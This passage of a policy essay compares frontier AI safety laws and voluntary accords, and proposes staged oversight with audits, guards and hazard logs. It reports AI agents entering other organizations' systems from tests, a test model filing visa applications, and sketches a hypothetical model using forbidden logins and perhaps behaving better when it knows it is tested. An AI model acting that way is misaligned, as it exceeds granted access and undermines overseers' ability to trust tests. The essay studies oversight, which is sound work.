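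| **Internal deployment** | Code: keep assessing risks | Cover it in the framework; send the state regular summaries | Cover it in the framework | Cover it in the framework; send the state regular summaries | Not mentioned separately |
| **Release** | Full risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | Public report | Public report | Public report | Monitor abilities and alignment |
| **After release** | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; annual audit | Outside assessment and board oversight |
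| **Who checks** | AI Office | Attorney general | State financial regulator and attorney general | Attorney general, emergency agency and outside auditors | Auditors the companies hire |
| **What follows a failure** | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible removal from the market | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | Fines | No legal penalty |

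California's law has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois delays some duties for another year, but law firms disagree about which. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety framework and the audits, while McDermott, writing before the governor signed the bill, listed public reports and the audits. The disagreement matters less for developers that operate in California, because they already have to publish both the framework and the reports there.

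### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a developer with revenue of several billion dollars plans a new model in January 2027. It trains the model from February to June, lets its staff use it widely from July, and releases it in America and Europe in December.

In January the developer already knows roughly how much computation the training will take, so it has two weeks to notify the European Commission that the model will cross the threshold. It can begin training without waiting for a reply. By then, the state laws require the developer to have published a framework, but nothing specific to this model.

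During training, a developer that signed the EU's Code runs short tests at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. The Code lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety measure but doesn't require it. A company that signed the White House Accord has to monitor the model's abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text. A developer that signed neither could finish training without facing a legal deadline for any particular test.

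In July the model goes to the developer's own engineers. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which makes clear that internal use does not count. But the developer's framework must also explain how the company reviews the risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, as it must before deployment. The law does not define "extensively", so a developer could exploit that word much as the Navy's assault ship program exploited "early".

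The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. The first summary covering this model might therefore arrive in October, after the developer's engineers have used it for three months. Illinois requires similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

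The strictest deadlines come in December. California requires a public report by the time third parties get the model, according to Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53*. The EU's Code requires a full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office. The public may read nothing about this model's risks until December, eleven months after the developer planned it and six months after training ended.

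### Rules that a developer writes for itself

The three state laws work in much the same way, by requiring the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Such commitments used to be voluntary, but under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation punishable by a fine.

This approach spares the state from deciding how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, which its officials probably couldn't do well, and lets a developer adopt a better test without waiting for a new regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework. New York and Illinois followed it closely.

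The weakness is that the developer chooses how much to promise. Suppose one company's framework says it will test every model for help with biological weapons before staff can use the model, while another's says it will "consider" such tests before release. Both frameworks could satisfy the law, but only the first would be easy to violate. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, like the promise in the Army's howitzer plan to keep skill creep "to a minimum".

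A developer can also change its framework. California requires it to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, which is the sort of change that the law makes public but does not prevent.

Lawyers disagree about how much the three states' laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as joining an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth for developers, who can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within the shortest deadline. The main exception is the Illinois audit.

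### What an auditor can check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

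A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it was supposed to do. An auditor could therefore catch a company that promised a biological test and skipped it, but would probably pass one that promised only to "consider" the test. The audit would be more useful if the law or the state also set minimum requirements for the company's framework.

The audit is annual, but developers release models throughout the year. If the auditor examines 2028 in January 2029, it will discover a test skipped on a model released in February 2028 eleven months late. The developer may have replaced the model by then, though the finding could still improve the next model. An annual audit is better suited to problems that persist, such as a safety team that nobody consults.

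The White House Accord reaches outside checks sooner but without a law behind it. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems
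- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company corrects the problems

*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft. The original text had no timeline or penalties. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but did not sign.

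On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance (as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

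These dates make the timing much clearer than it was in the original Accord, but their order is awkward. A company could hire its auditor a month before it decides what the controls have to achieve, and the board committee could review compliance on the day the standards first exist. The auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but would then be auditing its own advice. The audit itself has no completion deadline, so a company could meet every deadline by the end of January without any outsider having assessed a model.

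The companies also set the standards themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams and published frameworks, so the first deadlines may require little new work from them. The Accord's best feature is that its first layer explicitly mentions training. If the January standards specify which tests a company must run during training and what result should interrupt it, they would cover a stage that the state laws mostly leave to the developer's discretion.

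### Can an authority stop a model?

None of the five instruments requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Unlike a maker of infusion pumps, a frontier AI developer only has to publish or submit the required documents.

The EU comes closest. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. These powers can remove a model from the European market, but they wouldn't stop the company from training it or using it internally in the United States. A recall also can't retrieve weights people have already downloaded.

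The Code of Practice is stricter in its wording. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. However, the company itself decides whether they are, using criteria from its own framework.

The state laws rely on fines. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a company might care far more about the publicity than the money. But if delaying a release by a week would cost tens of millions of dollars, the fine alone would not give an executive enough reason to wait. SB 53 provides only for fines, but California's attorney general might still seek a court order under the state's general unfair competition law.

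McDermott notes that the Illinois law creates no private right of action, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue under it. Enforcement therefore depends on whether the attorney general and the emergency agency have enough staff to read the documents and are willing to bring a case.

Federal officials have even less formal power under the Accord. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

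The task force has nevertheless begun to act as if it could hold companies to account. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders then warned every company that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first official meeting, on October 15, did not discuss new laws or rules. It is therefore unclear what the task force would do to a company that ignored the warning. It has until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

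### Early evidence of compliance

The evidence so far is thin, and most of it concerns documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so developers could improve considerably by adopting measures that a competitor has already accepted. The standard was demanding, and the companies wrote these frameworks before California's law took effect. The scores also don't establish how carefully a company works, since it may ignore a strong framework or have careful engineers despite a weak one.

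The first public dispute over SB 53 was about ambiguous wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity ability as High. The group argued that, at that rating, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which the company had not applied. OpenAI replied that it had complied because it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

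OpenAI's reading may have been what the framework's writers intended. A regulator could have settled the question if it had written the rule, but the rule was written by OpenAI, the company accused of breaching it. California would have needed internal documents or a court to establish what the sentence meant.

In a later and more serious case, California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit is good evidence that a state will take a frontier developer to court, but because it came four months after the break-in, it doesn't show that the law can interrupt a dangerous test.

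The duty to report incidents may also not cover many of the problems developers have had. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. If nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive anyone, a developer could reasonably argue such a case falls outside the definition.

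These incidents were valuable warnings because little harm had resulted. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the federal task force, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. That list fits the known incidents better than California's definition does, but the system has no basis in statute.

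The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that has test agreements with five developers, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws, which together could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The case suggests that outside testers with good access find flaws a developer has missed, and that a developer will fix a flaw quickly when the fix is easy. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond if the center asked for a month's delay.

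The federal government has been moving back toward such testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order, one of the few American rules that applied before training, required developers to tell the government about large training runs they were planning. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "hastily dismantled" the old one, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

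According to a personal blog by Goryachev, the resulting framework involves testing up to 30 days before public release, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part. If that is right, testers get about half the time that one tester said it took to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. By then, a developer's staff may have been using the model for half a year.

### Proposals for stronger and weaker rules

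California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits from 2026, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Supporters argued that voluntary promises were too weak for risks this large. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate these risks.

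Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection has some merit, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The larger difference is that SB 53 dropped the duties before training and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

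New York's law went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have been hard to apply, because there is no agreed standard for how much risk is unreasonable, but it would have set a limit that developers could not change themselves.

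The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It would address the problem of late discovery by preventing the training run. The magazine Reason argued in November that the listed traits are so broad that the bill would criminalize existing AI. Even supporters of a ban would find the law difficult to draft, because it has to identify a forbidden model before anyone has built it and measured its capabilities.

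Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start", and according to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Making the four layers compulsory would extend them to Microsoft and Amazon and give the auditor's findings some legal weight. Each company would still set its own standards unless Congress also set a minimum.

Anthropic's draft federal bill falls between the Accord and a licensing system. Politico published the draft on October 16, while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would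 also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The critics have a good point that a developer could shop for a lenient evaluator if evaluators don't need licenses. Overriding state laws could also cancel the Illinois audit just before it begins. But the draft would let the federal government block a model, which no American law on this list does. Requiring a judge's approval also has a sensible purpose, because an administration that could block any model on its own authority might use that power against a company it disliked.

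The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is the larger difficulty for early safety work. A court might find the risk imminent if a developer were about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon. Halfway through the model's training, a judge would be much harder to persuade, because the model can't yet do what officials fear and most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers.

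## Designing a requirement for safety work throughout AI development

The Army could demand a helicopter engine that needed no extra mechanics because it was buying the engine, knew what the engine was for and could check the requirement by counting mechanics. A legislature that wants safety work throughout an AI model's development usually has none of these advantages. Some parts of the older mandates work without these advantages, but others need something to replace them.

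### How a model differs from a helicopter

Governments buy some AI services, but frontier developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a developer can turn down a government contract whose terms it dislikes and still sell its model. A government needs a law to set terms for every model. The closest precedent is the FDA's power over infusion pumps.

The Army also specified the Comanche before anyone built it, whereas developers discover some of what a model can do only after training it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), safety engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, explain why this difference matters. They divide the development of a critical system into eight steps. The last column of the table below applies their criticism to general-purpose models.

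| Step | An autopilot | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors that can fail | Customers choose it later |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Almost anything a user asks |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Developers mostly start from worst cases |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may be catastrophic | Few agreed standards |
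| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Repeat until the list is stable | Hard, because steps 1 to 4 are incomplete |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write the design | Training produces workings that nobody wrote |
| 7. Verify the finished system | Code review, analysis and tests | Tests from outside, which give low confidence |
| 8. Argue that the whole is safe | A case built on steps 1 to 7 | The same kind of case, on weaker evidence |

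According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident in a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7. They trace all such failures, including the 737 MAX crashes, to step 5. This is a sweeping claim, and they give no list of accidents to support it. But if they are roughly right, AI developers are weak at the step where aviation, a much more experienced industry, still fails.

A developer does know some things before training, such as how much computation it will use and what its previous model could do, so it can write conditional requirements. For example, it could require that a model found to be good at finding security flaws work without an internet connection until certain safeguards pass their tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend guards, which are simpler programs that check a system's actions as it runs. A guard can check whether a login is on an approved list even if no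 one understands why the model tried to use it.

Human factors engineers could often measure what they wanted, such as the time a mechanic takes to replace a part. Older safety-critical industries also have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't account for how likely people are to be harmed.

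Testing alone could not supply the missing number, because an engineer who saw no failures would need about three billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years, to be 95 percent confident of meeting the aviation standard. Aircraft engineers rely heavily on knowing how their systems work, but nobody understands a large model in that detail. Still, human factors specialists also began with few numbers beyond body measurements, and the Army had to develop others. AI researchers can already measure narrower things, such as how often a monitor catches a planted fault.

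AI development is also much faster. A MANPRINT assessment started six months before a milestone, but Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement learning run together took about two months. The Army could ask for easy maintenance without risking the loss of the Comanche to a foreign rival, but an AI developer that waits for approval may lose customers to a competitor in a country without the rule.

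Finally, a regulator would have to find people to represent outsiders whom AI development could harm, because a developer's customers have little reason to demand protection for them. The soldier who couldn't fit through the tank hatch worked for the buyer, but Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI evaluation whose agents broke into its systems. Security staff from hospitals and software companies could review a developer's test plans, much as soldiers reviewed drawings at the Comanche factory.

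### Requirements before training

AI developers can follow the Army's practice of writing requirements early if they write them conditionally. Before pretraining, a developer would give the regulator a short document listing the abilities it expects the model to have, how each could cause harm and what safeguards each would trigger. The developer would also specify in the document what text it will filter out, when it will run tests and which checkpoints it will keep. A table like the Army's crosswalk could list each hazard beside a requirement and a test, which would make a missing test easy to spot.

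Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want safety cases to begin this early. They object that most work on AI safety cases is only about whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, because the opportunity to add controls can shrink substantially after deployment. The Pentagon's guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), likewise states that testing in areas such as human-systems integration and emergent behavior should prevent costly rework.

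These arguments draw on experience with other systems and don't measure how much an early start helps a frontier model. The experiments on timing support a narrower rule, because filtering has to come first if the developer will publish the weights, but many habits can be addressed later. The document should therefore focus on decisions that are hard to reverse and set later deadlines for the rest.

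A developer could look for hazards using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts map who controls what and what information each controller gets, then ask how each control could fail, for instance by coming too late. They don't need accident probabilities, which nobody has for a new model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI and reports that it can reveal sources of harm in development and operation. But STPA depends on judgment, and two competent analysts may produce different lists of hazards. A regulator can therefore challenge gaps in a developer's list but shouldn't expect there to be a single correct one.

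The analysis should include any person whom the developer counts as a safeguard. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) describes an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a safety driver, but its designers chose not to have it alert the driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat. The car also could not detect that the driver was distracted. Cummings attributes such failures to engineers who overestimate the AI, which leaves a person to step in without enough time or information. A developer that promises human review of an agent's code should have to test how many bad changes the reviewers catch.

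A developer will also learn things during training that it could not have known beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues list this conflict between setting objectives early and revising them later as an open problem. One workable rule would let a developer tighten a requirement at any time, but loosen one only with outside consent and before it sees the relevant test result. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for audits, where the auditor records the questions, measures and success criteria in advance.

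### Binding limits and scores

The limit on mechanics for the T800 engine worked partly because it had a fixed baseline. Many AI developers instead assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the best existing one. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, even if every developer followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A binding limit should therefore refer to a fixed level of harm or a fixed date.

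Bid scoring applies less well to frontier AI, because a regulator doesn't choose between developers. Outsiders do score developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives one framework 25 percent for reporting its governance structure, because the framework describes the stages of a decision but not which bodies take part. A low score may embarrass a company, whereas a bidder could have lost the Comanche contract over its MANPRINT score.

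### Someone who can refuse

The format of milestone reviews carries over to AI development, with decision points before pretraining, before the main reinforcement learning run, before wide internal use and before release. Deciding who can refuse approval at these points is harder. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) modeled a generic developer from published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. It found a named official who could temporarily widen a model's deployment before an audit, but none with the authority to narrow deployment or pause a model.

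As the paper acknowledges, companies may have named these people internally, and the generic developer doesn't describe any particular company. But outsiders can't check whether someone holds a power if they don't know who that person is. A law could fix this with little burden on developers by making each one name one officer who can stop work at every decision point and whose pay does not depend on the release date.

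The regulator would need its own power to refuse, because the officer still works for the company. Requiring approval for every step would be too slow, so work could proceed unless the regulator objects within, say, ten working days. Only models that cross a danger threshold would need active approval. An understaffed office would let most work through under this rule, as it would under the Navy's or the Army's, so the law would also have to fund staff.

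### Assessors with access and independence

The need for independent specialists carries over to AI development almost unchanged. MANPRINT specialists had extensive experience with human-systems integration but lacked the authority to make changes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force have an advocate for AI testing with both that experience and the authority to make changes on behalf of its leaders.

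Outside assessors also need enough access to see problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Their estimates date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
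| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Follow the whole company for years and review major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Monitor continuously, inspect hardware and look for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

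They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 for the most advanced developers in the near term. Level 1 is not enough for safety work throughout development, because auditors who examine one system for a few weeks could approve a well-behaved public model and never see a riskier internal one. Level 2 would let auditors check afterwards whether the developer had followed its plan. Auditors don't review training runs as they happen until level 3, so a law that required outside review at every decision point today would demand something that may not yet exist.

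Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would add about 0.3 percent to the cost of a $300 million training run. Qualified people are harder to find, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

### Tests that expire and findings that need an answer

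Patriot's assessors kept using questionnaires after automation had changed the operators' job. A similar failure is more likely with AI because AI products change so often. Cummings argues that the usual sequence of developmental tests followed by operational tests is not sustainable for systems with embedded AI, and that developers should test again after any meaningful change to the software. But nobody has settled which changes count as meaningful.

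Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusion should expire when the conditions it depends on change, such as the model version or the tools the model can use. A regulator could likewise approve each test method for a year, after which developers could rely on it only if the regulator had checked it against recent failures. The Army had no such rule for MANPRINT, although its specialists would have benefited from one.

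The Army's requirement for a "get well" plan for equipment faults transfers best to AI development, provided the plan covers every kind of fault. Feakins and colleagues describe a hazard log, which records each danger and what the developer is doing about it, and a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the usual test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

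Bloomfield and Rushby add a way to handle disagreement. Anyone reviewing a safety case can record a doubt about a particular claim, and the developer must refute the doubt or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is complete. But when a risk falls on outsiders, the developer shouldn't be able to accept it alone, because that would mean weighing its own interests against harm to others.

### One release, from plan to customer

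Suppose a developer plans a model that will carry out tasks on company networks without supervision. It will host the model itself.

| Month | Decision | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| January | Start pretraining | Hazards, data filter, conditional limits and test dates |
| March | Start the main reinforcement learning run | Tests of the base model, and a review of the graders and tasks |
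| June | Let 2,000 employees use the model | An outside assessor's tests, a list of permissions and a monitoring plan |
| September | Sell access to customers | A complete safety case and an answer to every finding |

One hazard on the January list is that the model might use a login nobody gave it. The developer sets the limit for this at fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, measured in a copy of its own network. It makes the executive in charge of internal tools responsible for this risk until release.

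In June the assessor runs 3,000 tasks, and the model uses a forbidden login in 12 of them. A model exactly at the limit would do this 12 or more times in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tests, so chance is a poor explanation. The assessor sends the executive a draft so the company can correct factual errors, and records the finding in the hazard log. Employees don't get access to the model, and the executive has ten working days to respond.

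The training team argues that the model knew the network was a copy and would behave better on the real one. This could be true, but it could also be a convenient label, as "training issue" was for Patriot. The rule therefore gives the executive a choice between testing the explanation and treating the finding as real.

The executive treats it as real. The team spends two weeks on further training and adds a guard that checks every login against an approved list. In 3,000 new tasks, the model tries a forbidden login five times, and the guard blocks all five. If these tasks resemble real work, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of successful forbidden logins is below about 1 in 1,000 tasks.

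The model now meets the January limit but still tries to use forbidden logins. The assessor records this as a doubt. The company's safety officer accepts it in writing for internal use, on condition that the model can't change the guard. If the assessor considers this unreasonable, it can ask the regulator to extend the hold. The regulator doesn't extend it, and employees start using the model about a month late.

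In September the company wants to sell the model to hospitals. The guard worked because the developer had a complete list of its own logins, but it has no such list for a hospital. The June acceptance therefore lapses, and the head of product becomes the owner. The company builds a version of the guard that each hospital can set up and tries it with 15 hospital administrators. Four of them accidentally leave it open to every login.

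The Army might have responded with a longer training course, but a rule like the FDA's requires the head of product to change the design and provide new test data. In the new design, the guard blocks every login until an administrator approves it, and none of the 15 new administrators who set it up left it open. The regulator can let the release go ahead, though a test this small could easily miss a rarer mistake.

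### Paperwork, capture and delay

A requirement like this could produce many documents but little safety, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster is a worse precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge there beneath formal compliance.

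The best defense is to require fewer documents and more tests that a system could fail. In the hypothetical release, the useful evidence came from 6,000 tasks and 30 administrators, and the paperwork mainly ensured that somebody had to act on it. A regulator could also pick a few tests each year and have another assessor repeat them. This would catch fabricated or careless results, but it wouldn't help if everyone had missed the same hazard.

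Standards could also come too early. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards may take years to update while AI changes within months, and that companies may optimize for the test instead of safety. Some researchers want to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards, but Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. They seem right that methods should stay flexible, since even well-informed researchers have been wrong about which early measures would work. But a law can specify who must respond to a finding, and by when, without prescribing a method. Too much flexibility is also risky, because companies could look for an assessor who interprets the standard generously.

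A developer could also capture its overseers simply by employing most of the people who understand the subject. The FAA was tempted to rely on Boeing's staff for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that would inspect AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. They also want payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on developers could do this if the oversight body assigned the auditors. Strict limits on moving between companies and audit firms would be harder to apply while experts are so scarce, so they suggest that a company's recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

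The burden on small firms depends on where the law sets its threshold. A $1 million audit would add 10 percent to the cost of a $10 million training run. Exempting firms with low revenue, as the state laws largely do, could leave a dangerous model unregulated, while a threshold based on a model's capabilities would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable. A better compromise would apply the same duties to every model above a danger threshold and use the levy to pay for small developers' audits.

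Approval would delay useful models, just as it delays better infusion pumps. Short deadlines for the regulator would limit the delay, provided that they are paused while a developer withholds information. Foreign competition is a harder problem. A country can apply its rules to any model sold there, but it can't easily inspect a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 audits might eventually let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with shared standards. Until such audits are feasible, a strict national rule could put domestic developers at a disadvantage.

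### Liability and government purchasing

A government could instead let people sue developers for the harm they cause. This would address the problem of the badly placed filter, where the manager paid and somebody else saved, because the developer would pay for both the safeguard and the accident. It would also protect outsiders without requiring a regulator to know the right test in advance.

Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law already points this way, because courts can consider what was reasonable as well as what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, and neither did most others. The court still found that the tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver would have cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. A court might similarly find that a developer should have run a cheap, well-known test that its rivals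 also skipped. But applying that precedent to a frontier model would require proving what caused the harm, which could be difficult if the developer kept poor records.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. If it considers only its own losses, it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though spending 20 times as much could be worthwhile for society.

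American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, which helps victims receive money quickly but does not limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues think similar caps could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield from liability in exchange for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off. Their warning is persuasive because a cap further weakens developers' incentive to invest in safety, which is already too small. A government that offers a cap should demand much more than a level 1 audit in return.

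Government purchasing would restore some of the Army's old advantages. An agency could score safety separately when it compares bids, write limits into the contract and send its own staff to try the system during development. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits for government purchases, especially in health and defense, as a compromise between a general law and doing nothing. An agency can often start without new legislation.

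However, some frontier developers don't sell to governments, and an agency that badly wants a model may waive its own terms, as program managers did with human factors requirements. The agency would also need to publish its terms well before the purchase, because otherwise the company would have already trained the model. An agency that wants a model with filtered training data in 2028 should tell developers in 2027, while they are still choosing the data.
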